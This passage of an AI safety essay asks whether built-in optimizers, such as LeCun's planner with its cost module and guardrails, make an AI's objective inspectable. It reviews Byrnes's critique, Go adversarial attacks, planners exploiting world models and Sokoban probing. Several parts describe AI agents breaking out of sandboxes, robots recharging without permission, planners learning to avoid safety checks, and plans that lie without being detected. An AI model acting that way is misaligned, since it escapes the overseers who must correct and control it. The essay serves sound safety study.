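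Dalrymple reasoned that if searching at run time helps, engineers should already be doing it on purpose. He found quite a few systems built to search this way, including controllers for vehicles, power grids and heating systems, although some people had taken the apparent lack of such systems in 2019 as evidence that learned search wouldn't be competitive either. The heating controller learned a building's physical properties by imitating expert demonstrations. Another system put a convex optimization layer on top of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. It noticeably outperformed BERT alone and slightly outperformed a 340-million-parameter version.

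The BERT result is relevant to Dalrymple's main condition, that the built-in optimizer must not make the network worse at its task. If it does, gradient descent can still lower the training loss by developing a better search in the learned parts, where the objective is hidden again. Dalrymple also wrote that hard-coding an optimizer doesn't rule out learned search. He expected the approach to work only in combination with other safety methods, and he wasn't confident enough to recommend it as a research direction.

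### LeCun's objective-driven architecture

The best-known plan for a general AI system built around a hand-written optimizer comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He set it out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since left Meta to build such systems at his own company, AMI Labs, which has a reported $1 billion in funding (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026).

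Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an AI system with six modules. For example, if a kitchen robot has to slice bread while a person stands nearby, the configurator sets up the other modules for this task. The perception module estimates the current state from the robot's sensors, and a short-term memory keeps track of current and predicted states and their costs. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The world model should be able to represent several possible futures, since the person might step closer or stay still. The cost module gives the predicted states a number that LeCun calls discomfort, and the actor looks for the sequence with the lowest total discomfort. The robot makes the first movement and then plans again.

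The cost module has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. It covers immediate harms such as damage to the robot or a broken rule of behaviour. The critic is a trained network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. A simplified version of the actor's problem is

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} c(\hat{z}_t) + V_\phi(\hat{z}_H)$$

where $\hat{z}_t$ is the state that the world model predicts after $t$ of the actions in $a$, $c$ is the intrinsic cost, and $V_\phi$ is the critic's estimate of all costs after the last predicted step, $H$. The critic is a value network, so an auditor can't simply read it. But it has a definite job, and engineers can compare its estimates with the costs that later occur. It is much like the directly trained reward predictor that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind.

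The configurator makes the objective harder to inspect because it can change the cost from one task to the next. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, which Vendrov wrote soon after LeCun's paper appeared, reports that LeCun would perhaps let the configurator set only the relative weights of a few fixed drives. That would make the agent easier to control and predict, but an auditor would still need to know the current weights as well as the drives.

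In the slides for *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun claims that such systems will be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training, which can make a language model less likely to produce harmful outputs but adds no step that checks each output against a rule. In LeCun's design, the cost module evaluates every plan. The slides include guardrail objectives, which are unchangeable cost terms that apply to every predicted state in a plan, not just the final one. He describes the procedure as identical to model predictive control and notes that it can plan for the worst of several predicted futures instead of the average.

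In a 2025 post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun proposed building AI systems that can act only to achieve the goals people set for them, within limits set by guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports some simpler ones from the same post, such as not swinging an arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. A rule like this would be easier to write than one requiring empathy, because a program can compute the distance between the knife and the people from a state that contains their positions, while nobody has a comparable formula for empathy.

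He kept to this position in 2026. The slides for his Brown University lecture *World Models* (2026) again use guardrail objectives to implement the safety constraints. He told the audience that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions and that this might be dangerous, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul that October, he said that objective-driven systems could evaluate safety constraints before acting, whereas fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a language model completely. He conceded that this wouldn't be simple but considered it an engineering problem, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026).

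In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), LeCun says that the agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky. He doesn't blame recent incidents like this on agents having bad objectives. If he is right, a planner with the same task and no guardrail against break-ins might well have done the same thing. The safety of his design therefore has to come from the guardrails rather than from planning alone.

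There is little evidence yet about how well such guardrails would work. In LeCun's diagram of a working robot planner in the 2026 slides, the cost is the distance to a target state, with no guardrail term. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has replied that the design could be controllable only if someone solves a hard problem about the intrinsic cost.

### Checking a plan before carrying it out

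A planner of this kind predicts a future before acting to bring it about, and Vendrov's main safety argument relies on this. The agent chooses an action because its world model predicts that the action will lead to a low-cost state. If the world model does nothing except predict, its internal states describe what it expects to happen. People who learned to decode those states could then see what the agent was planning and block any plan that included a catastrophe. The rule would be

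$$\text{carry out } a^* \text{ only if } \hat{z}_t(a^*) \notin B \text{ for every } t \le H$$

where $B$ is the set of states that the overseers want to rule out.

This check can help even if the agent is planning for something its designers never intended, because the overseers can still stop it if they recognise the catastrophe in its predictions. For a state in $B$ to occur within the planning horizon, either the world model must have failed to predict it or the check must have missed it. If the first happens for at most 1% of plans and the second for at most 2%, such a state gets past the check for at most 3%. Engineers would have to measure these rates on the plans that the search selects, because a search for low costs can favour plans whose costs the world model underestimates. The check also doesn't cover anything that happens after the last predicted step.

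Vendrov describes several ways the argument could fail. A sufficiently powerful agent could learn to model the safety checks and avoid them. If designers train the modules together, the world model or the configurator might learn to influence actions, and the predicted states would no longer be pure predictions. Vendrov also suggests that checking could take a lot of resources, perhaps ten times as much for each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. He compares this safety work to that on self-driving cars, where engineers can understand and debug each component separately but still have to do a huge amount of testing on how the components interact.

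Readers of his post disagreed about how much the separation into modules would help. One objected that the world model is still a large collection of vectors produced by gradient descent, and that people might not understand a cost function defined on them. Someone answered that decoding a predicted state may be hard, but should be much easier than working out an agent's aims from a network that outputs actions directly. Another reader doubted that gradient descent would produce a second optimizer in a system that already has one. Someone replied that every module has to optimize something to do its job.

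### Constraints that hold by construction

Argmin layers with hard constraints provide firmer evidence. If an OptNet layer includes the constraint $Gz \le h$, its output satisfies that constraint whatever numbers the earlier layers supply, as long as a solution exists and the solver finds it. The solver enforces the constraint regardless of the training data, so the guarantee also holds off-distribution.

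Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, used this to limit the differences between groups in a network's predictions. Their layer takes a batch of raw predictions $z$ and returns the closest predictions that obey the limit. With two groups, one version is

$$g(z) = \arg\min_{y} \; \lVert y - z \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left| \bar{y}_0 - \bar{y}_1 \right| \le \epsilon$$

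where $\bar{y}_0$ and $\bar{y}_1$ are the average predictions for the two groups in the batch. Suppose two applicants from one group have raw scores of 0.8 and 0.6, two from another have 0.5 and 0.3, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The averages are 0.3 apart, so the layer lowers the first two scores to 0.7 and 0.5 and raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

An auditor can find and read this rule and predict that the two averages will never differ by more than 0.1 in any batch. But the rule guarantees less than the word "fairness" might suggest, because two people with similar records can still get very different scores, and a person's score depends on who else is in the batch. The rule also applies to average scores, not final yes-or-no decisions, because rules about decisions would make the problem non-convex.

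A limit that holds in every batch may not hold overall. Suppose one batch contains nine people from group 0 and one from group 1, all with scores of 0.8, and another contains one person from group 0 and nine from group 1, all with scores of 0.2. There is no gap within either batch, but over both batches group 0 averages 0.74 and group 1 averages 0.26. Troxell and colleagues prove that the overall gap is at most

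$$\epsilon + \Delta R \left( \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{1-q} \right)$$

where $q$ is group 0's overall share of the people, $\Delta$ is the largest difference between $q$ and that group's share of any batch, and $R$ is the largest group average in any batch, ignoring its sign. If every batch has the same mix of groups, $\Delta$ is zero and the limit holds overall.

Very small batches need a different method, because enforcing the limit on each one would distort the predictions too much. The layer instead adds a penalty to its objective, equal to the gap multiplied by the batch size and a multiplier $\lambda$. The multiplier rises after a batch that exceeds the limit and falls after one that stays below it. Troxell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average gap, weighted by batch size, is at most $\epsilon$ as the number of batches approaches infinity. The theorem doesn't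 bound the gap for a particular batch or the average after a fixed number of batches.

Troxell and colleagues also trained ordinary networks whose training loss included a penalty for unfairness. This comparison resembles LeCun's contrast between design and fine-tuning. In one experiment, the networks predicted employees' wages under ten fairness constraints, and the network with the layer satisfied all ten. The ordinary networks satisfied one, nine and ten constraints with penalty weights of 1, 10 and 100, respectively. The one that satisfied all ten had a higher mean squared error than the network with the layer (0.0933 compared with 0.0834). Penalties were also unreliable on synthetic data, even though the researchers had used validation data to choose the weight. In one setting, the gap was seven times larger than desired in 7 of the 11 violations.

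The guarantee holds even if the network is trained without the layer. Troxell and colleagues also trained networks this way and applied the same projection to their predictions afterwards, and the projected predictions satisfied all the constraints in the wage, loan and image experiments. Training with the layer mainly improved accuracy. One image model recognised smiles with 91.8% accuracy when trained with the layer, compared with 88.8% when the projection was applied afterwards. This is encouraging for Dalrymple's condition about performance, though the layer did worse than other methods on six to eight of the 32 synthetic datasets when the batches were large and the limits on predictions were tight.

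### Constraints on a robot

The guarantee is weaker for a robot's safety rules than for fairness constraints, because fairness constraints apply to the network's own outputs, while safety rules are mostly about what happens in the world. Suppose the cart from the previous section, which starts at 0 and has its goal at 1, must not go past 0.8, and the world model predicts that an action $u$ will move it by $u$. With no penalty on effort, a planner that treats the rule as a hard constraint will choose $u = 0.8$. If the cart really moves by $1.1u$, it will end up at 0.88. The constraint guaranteed only that the predicted position would be within the limit. A limit on $u$ itself would hold even if the world model were wrong.

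The guarantee is weaker still if the rule is only a cost. Suppose the planner minimises

$$(u-1)^2 + w \max(0,\, u - 0.8)^2$$

where $w$ is the weight on the guardrail. With $w = 1$ it chooses 0.9, with $w = 9$ it chooses 0.82, and no finite weight brings it all the way down to 0.8. The form of the penalty matters here. If the penalty were proportional to the excess instead of its square, any weight of at least 0.4 would keep the planned position at exactly 0.8.

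LeCun's diagrams show guardrails as costs, but AMI Labs describes planning "subject to safety guardrails", which in optimization would normally mean hard constraints. So it is unclear which kind of guarantee the company's systems would offer, even if their world models were perfect.

### A route planner that engineers can correct

Engineers have read and adjusted the objective of Google's route planner, by tuning penalties in one version and looking up individual roads in another. A route's score is the sum of its segments' scores, so engineers can calculate the exact effect of an edit. If they add a three-minute penalty to one road, every route that uses the road once gets three minutes worse, and routes that avoid it are unaffected. The planner will then stop using the road for any trip where the best route avoiding it was less than three minutes worse. Engineers can work this out in advance,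 even for trips that nobody has driven.

If its search is exact, the planner finds a route that scores best under the current rewards, but drivers may not like it. The precise effect of an edit also depends on the handwritten parts of the system, since the states are places on a map and each reward belongs to a named road. Changing one weight in LeCun's critic could change its estimates for many states at once, and an engineer would have to run the planner to find out which actions changed.

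## The case that it only moves the problem elsewhere

Someone who builds LeCun's planner will know where its objective is, but will still have to decide what to put in it. Critics think this decision is the hard part, and that the terms people care about most will end up inside learned networks. The most detailed version of this argument is Byrnes's reply to LeCun, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023).

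### What goes into the cost module

LeCun's paper has only a few sentences on what the code for the intrinsic cost might contain. The cost might rise when the robot is low on power or in pain. It might fall when the robot encounters something new, when people praise it, or when people nearby are happy.

Byrnes argues that the terms of the objective that are easy to write could lead the robot to act against its users. A program can measure hunger by checking the battery. But if the robot's world model predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that let it recharge without their permission will score better. Curiosity creates a similar incentive if people might run out of interesting things for the robot to do. An auditor who read this code would find a battery check and a measure of novelty, but nothing about escaping human control.

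Deleting these terms wouldn't help much. The system may need curiosity to learn at all. Also, most ambitious goals, such as designing a better solar cell, are easier to achieve with more resources and no risk of being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

The terms about people are harder to write, because no sensor measures joy. Byrnes guesses that LeCun would have people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions like "Is a human praising me right now?" and "Is a human in pain right now?" A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Engineers would then freeze its weights and put it in the cost module. If this network scores predicted states, the planner solves

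$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[ c_0(\hat{z}_t) - P_\psi(\hat{z}_t) \right] + V_\phi(\hat{z}_H)$$

where $c_0$ contains the handwritten terms, $P_\psi$ is the learned prosociality score, and $V_\phi$ is the critic. Only $c_0$ is now code that a person can read. $P_\psi$ has to generalise from the labelled frames to everything the robot will encounter later. $V_\phi$ has to generalise from costs the robot has already experienced to the costs of plans unlike any it has tried. Freezing $P_\psi$ stops later training from corrupting it, but doesn't correct any mistakes it already has.

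Even perfect generalisation might not be enough. Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin so that they keep thanking it. This scene would get excellent ratings on every question, because the people are near the AI, seem joyful, praise it and feel no pain.

### Why a planner finds the errors

Engineers usually test a network on typical inputs, but a planner compares many plans and keeps the one with the best estimated score, which is unlikely to be typical. That score may be good because the plan is good or because the network's estimate is wrong. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI's prosociality score responds to films of happy people as well as to real happy people. The AI starts making its own films and discovers that certain odd textures push the score far higher. Byrnes therefore calls both generalisation problems adversarial, "with the adversary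 being the AI itself".

Suppose a network scores 99.9% of plans accurately, but the remaining 0.1% are disasters that it rates above all the others. A planner using this same network will choose a disaster about 1% of the time if it compares 10 random plans, 63% of the time if it compares 1,000, and 99% of the time if it compares 5,000.

One remedy is to penalise plans that differ too much from the training data. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but worries that it would also stop the AI from having new ideas. He predicts in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) that disappointed developers would turn the penalty down until the problem came back. He counts AMI Labs among the efforts that worry him. He excludes language models from this argument because he thinks their outputs still come mostly from imitating people. He answers the objection that real agents don't maximise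 their objectives perfectly by saying that an imperfect maximiser can still be indifferent to whether people live or die.

### Leventov's reply

The most concrete change to LeCun's design that Roman Leventov proposes in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) is an "Altruism Controller", a module that records how much prosocial and self-interested terms usually contribute to the robot's choices in each context. Saving power and gathering information may reasonably dominate when the robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, but the happiness of the people around it should matter more when it plans a whole day. If self-interest contributes more than usual to a plan, or the context is completely new, the controller makes the system reconsider the plan at a higher level or reconfigures the actor.

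Leventov also proposed adding parts to the critic to check whether a plan is consistent with human ethics, psychology, physics and other disciplines. He suggested that data from brain implants could show more directly whether people are unhappy, though he thought such access might be dangerous. He argued that institutions would have to give AI systems good incentives, since people too are vulnerable to things that evolution didn't prepare them for, such as social media.

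He conceded that none of this is provably safe, but said the same was true of nearly every other practical approach. Byrnes replied that he wouldn't know what code to write for the new parts of the critic, even if only one person's opinion counted.

The Altruism Controller does take advantage of LeCun's separate cost terms, because it compares two contributions that would be hard to compare in a network that never computes them separately. But it probably wouldn't catch the AI that makes strange films. The AI's plan exploits an error in the prosociality score, so the controller would record the plan as unusually prosocial. The extra parts of the critic would also be learned networks, with their own errors that the planner could find.

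### Go: a clear goal and a learned estimate

Byrnes's examples are thought experiments, and critics of his view could blame the vagueness of goals like human happiness. The goal of Go is not vague, because the rules define winning and a program can compute the result of any finished game. An auditor who reads such an objective learns something important. As Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), swapping the rewards for winning and losing would make a program like AlphaZero learn to lose.

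But a Go program can rarely search to the end of the game. KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, relies on a value network that estimates its chance of winning from a given position. In the standard form of its tree search, the next move to explore is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average of the value estimates for the positions explored so far after move $a$. $P(a)$ is the policy prior, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves from that position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term directs some of the search to promising moves that it has rarely tried. Unless the search reaches a finished game, it maximises the learned estimate of winning.

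In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could make only legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network during training. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position explored). At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, while the adversary loses to amateurs.

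KataGo misjudged certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones. It typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost such a group. More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

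KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version playing at only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary used a slight variation of the same strategy to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For nine rounds, they alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary against it. The final KataGo usually beat the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits per move. A different adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, did well only when KataGo searched less. The table gives each adversary's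 results at two amounts of search.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins with less search | Same adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| Extra training, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Extra training, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |

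The 27% figure comes from the team's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues found another adversary that won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 visits, so the extra training hadn't solved the problem even when KataGo used a lot of search. They also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently, but an adversary still beat that program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect the cause may be self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents that reason as it does.

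These results show that a system with a clear goal can still fail badly because a learned estimate is wrong. They are weaker evidence for Byrnes's claim that a planner finds its own errors, because a trained opponent led the game into positions that KataGo misjudged.

### Planners that exploit their world models

Experiments on robot planning test that claim more directly, because there is no opponent. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, worked with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts how actions change the output of a frozen image encoder. Their planner starts with random actions and improves them by gradient descent on the predicted distance to a goal image. To find out whether the plans really worked, they ran the actions in a simulator and computed

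$$\Delta = \lVert z_{\text{real}} - z_g \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \hat{z}_{\text{pred}} - z_g \rVert_2^2$$

where $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal, $\hat{z}_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted final state, and $z_{\text{real}}$ is the encoder's output for the state that the simulator actually reached. A large positive $\Delta$ means the plan is worse than predicted. In a maze task, $\Delta$ kept growing as gradient descent continued. The cross-entropy method, which samples plans instead of following gradients, produced almost no gap.

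The team tried two ways to retrain the world model. One was to run the planner's own action sequences in the simulator and add the results to the training data. The other was adversarial training, which looks for small changes to the states and actions that make the prediction as bad as possible, then trains the model to predict well anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \left[ \max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 \right]$$

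Here $f_\theta$ is the world model, and the changes $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are limited in size. The table shows the percentage of 50 trials in which the planner reached the goal, replanning after each action.

| Task | Gradient planner | After retraining on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
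| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Two rooms and a door | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-joint arm | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Retraining on the planner's own mistakes helped only in the maze, which suggests that unfamiliar states were only part of the problem. Adversarial training also smoothed the predicted cost, leaving fewer spurious low points for gradient descent to find.

The cross-entropy method also has this problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran its plan in a simulator after every round of search, without replanning. In the task with two rooms, again with DINO-WM, the plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. As in the arithmetic above, more search with the same model led to worse choices.

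Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%. It was zero for DINO-WM in the maze, which fits the earlier finding of almost no gap there.

The failures were also hard to detect from inside the model. In the two-room task, the predicted cost barely distinguished plans that worked from plans that had gone wrong. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%, but didn't reduce it in a task with a robot arm and a cube.

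A "round-trip check" did help. A small extra network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement needed to get the robot from one to the other. If the plan contains a movement of 10 centimetres but the predicted states are consistent with only 2, the plan gets a penalty. In the two-room task, the check raised success from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time in the team's tests.

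The failures in the two-room task occurred because some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and the planner exploited the resulting errors. Correcting the labels and retraining the world model gave a success rate of 82%. An auditor who inspected the objective, which was the distance to a goal, couldn't have found the labeling errors.

Other planners show fewer signs of exploiting their models. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the returns several planners predicted in a navigation task with the returns they received. All were too optimistic by nearly the same amount, and a planner that combined gradients with sampling exploited the model no more than sampling alone did. The purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic over longer horizons, but not over the shortest.

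There is also a theoretical reason to expect some exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. If a planner can choose any policy, including ones that change over time, the paper proves that every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial, with every policy equally good. But the theorem doesn't say that a planner will find such a pair, or that the loss will be large. The paper also defines a relaxed form of exploitation and derives a horizon within which planning can avoid it.

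### Networks without a built-in optimizer also make mistakes

Defenders of built-in optimizers can reply that every neural network has blind spots, and the Go experiments support them. KataGo's network lost all 1,048 games against the main adversary when it played without search, so search hadn't created the weakness. Adding search made KataGo harder to beat.

More search helped KataGo and hurt the robot planner, probably because their world models differ. KataGo looks ahead using the exact rules of Go, so a deeper search can reach the real consequences of a bad move and correct the value network. The robot planner looks ahead using learned predictions, and a longer search only uses the same predictions more often. A built-in search is therefore safer when people can write the world model by hand.

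Removing the search at run time doesn't necessarily remove the exploitation. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained through a frozen world model. One of the paper's world models predicted that a robot's gripper would pick up a cube even when it missed, and the trained planner exploited this error. Better search couldn't fix the error, but retraining the world model on the planner's failures and then retraining the planner helped. In the hardest setting, with another world model, success rose from 66.6% to 84.8%. The paper doesn't establish when exploitation will return.

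The claimed advantage of networks with built-in optimizers is that people can inspect their objectives and know what to expect. Other networks make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to call built-in optimizers worse just for making them, but the mistakes of other networks don't support the claim about inspection.

### Reading an objective and predicting behaviour

An auditor could read KataGo's goal correctly and still be surprised when it loses to a player that amateurs can beat. An auditor of the two-room planner would also need to know how many rounds the search ran, as with a solver that stops early.

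A readable objective can also mislead someone about what it rewards. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same in practice, although the first sounds much better, because the program can penalize only the lies it detects. A plan to lie without being detected would receive no penalty under either description.

An auditor also can't always infer a bad objective from a bad decision. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a faulty world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some different reward function would produce the same reversal under a perfect model. The auditor therefore couldn't tell from that choice alone whether the objective or the world model was at fault.

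Testing can provide some information that reading can't. Tian and colleagues suggest running a planner on about 50 problems and counting how many it solves but then loses as the search continues. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a certificate based on a world model's predicted improvement over always taking the same action, minus an allowance for the model's errors. A world model passes if no fixed action appears to beat the planner by more than a chosen tolerance. That is a weak standard for a robot working near people, and both methods depend on which situations engineers choose to test.

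Byrnes himself thinks the separation into parts has some value. In the comments on his 2023 post, he wrote that even if nobody can interpret the trillion numbers inside a world model or a critic, engineers gain something from knowing where each one is, what it does and how training updates it. That knowledge let the robotics teams compare predictions with outcomes, trace a failed grasp to the world model, and repair that model without changing the objective.

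## The case for reading learned search directly

A built-in optimizer gives an auditor a place to look for the objective. Supporters of a third view hope that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's weights and internal activity mean, will show where to look in ordinary networks too. If it does, designers can train whichever network does the task best and inspect it afterwards, without needing to choose an architecture for its readable objective.

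### Retargeting the search

Many plans for making AI safe are complicated schemes that would work better with good interpretability tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people with such tools could skip the schemes, find a model's search process, and give it a different goal.

By "search" he means a process that accepts a goal from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it:

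$$\text{plan} = \text{Search}(g, s)$$

where $g$ is the goal and $s$ is the situation. Suppose a model searches for answers that will get high ratings, and it also has an internal concept of what the user wants. Engineers would find that concept, find the search, and connect the concept to the search in place of $g$. The rest of the model would stay as it was.

The method depends on two assumptions. The model must have an internal concept that matches what people want it to aim for, which Wentworth expects because he thinks different minds tend to learn similar concepts from the same world. It must also have learned a general-purpose search, as Hubinger and colleagues feared. Wentworth concedes that engineers might have to write the target in the model's own "concept-language" instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the procedure during training before the model develops a bad goal.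 He wouldn't trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

One reader noted that the proposal also works if programmers write the search themselves. Finding the search is then trivial, but they still have to decide which concepts to value and how to handle cases that a concept doesn't clearly cover. So even if the proposal succeeded, people would face much the same problem that Byrnes found in LeCun's cost module.

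### How much of a search depends on its goal

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that important AI systems would contain a search that people could retarget. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, in which case most of its skill lies in generating those plans. If a model generates ten plans for getting high ratings and engineers make it choose the one that best serves the user, they still get only the best of those ten.

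Wentworth replied that good search methods produce their own rules of thumb for any goal. A program searching for a way through a maze, for example, can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a rough guide to any destination. Another commenter offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample, because its search is general but its rules of thumb are about winning. If it were retargeted to have as many pawns as possible, those rules would be nearly useless, and its tables of solved endgames would be completely useless. Wentworth accepted that specialised systems might be like this, but thought most of the danger would come from general ones.

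The two sides moved closer after Wentworth explained that he imagined a search that calls itself on smaller problems, and that engineers would replace only the outermost goal. Shah found this plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in such a system, though he still expected real systems to rely more on habits suited to their training. He also pointed out that the method needs nearly complete interpretability tools. It is useful for an overseer to learn that a model is thinking about pathogens, but that alone isn't enough to retarget a search.

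Training may not produce such a search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the argument that networks will learn to search because a search is a compact way to describe good behaviour. A short program can take very long to run, whereas a network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, and heuristics may be a better use of it than comparing candidates. The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. Sokoban is a similar task, so it's a favourable place to look for learned search.

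### A network that learned to plan

In Sokoban, a player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on levels with four boxes using only rewards. They gave it no planner, but its memory matches the layout of the board. The memory has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid whose squares correspond to the board's squares. The network updates all three layers three times before every move.

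After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels. It also behaved as if it planned. When the team made it stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, and when they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. But a network that used learned heuristics without planning might do this too, so later researchers examined its internals.

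Bush and colleagues, whose study showed that such an agent forms and revises plans, used linear probes. A probe is a very simple model trained to predict something from a network's activity. For each square, theirs took the 32 numbers $g$ that one layer held there and computed

$$\ell_k = w_k \cdot g$$

for five possible answers $k$: the next box to leave this square will go up, down, left or right, or no box will ever leave it. The highest score is the probe's prediction. Reading the whole board this way gives a map of arrows, often running from a box to a target. A probe that saw only the picture of the board did far worse, so most of the information came from the network's own computation.

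They then used the same vectors to change the plan. Adding $w_k$ to the activity at a square pushes the network towards answer $k$. The team built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They added the "never" vector along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the last layer made the agent take the long route 98.8% of the time and push the box along the long route 80.6% of the time. Random vectors of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

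### Reading a plan and controlling it

Those levels were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and tested probes on hard levels. The probe for boxes could predict over 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. To edit a plan, they made the smallest change to the activity $h$ that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

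$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector. With $p = (1, 2)$ and $h = (3, 0)$, the score is 3. To raise it to 8, the formula changes $h$ to $(4, 2)$.

An edit moved the box in the intended direction 49.3% of the time. The network seemed to resist pushes that would trap a box, so the team also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the rate to 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rate was only 20.7% even by this looser measure, although the probe predicted those movements fairly well. A probe can therefore find information that has little effect on what the network does.

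The researchers edited the network's plan rather than its goal, so this is not quite what Wentworth proposed. When they stopped enforcing a poor plan, the network usually made a better one and followed it. They also trained a probe to predict which target would receive the next box. Using this probe to edit the network's activity had the intended effect only 4.6% of the time, or 13.2% by the generous count.

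Reading the plan explained some strange behaviour. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans were worse than usual when it started circling and improved faster while it circled. When they gave the network six idle steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to get more time to plan.

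### The algorithm inside

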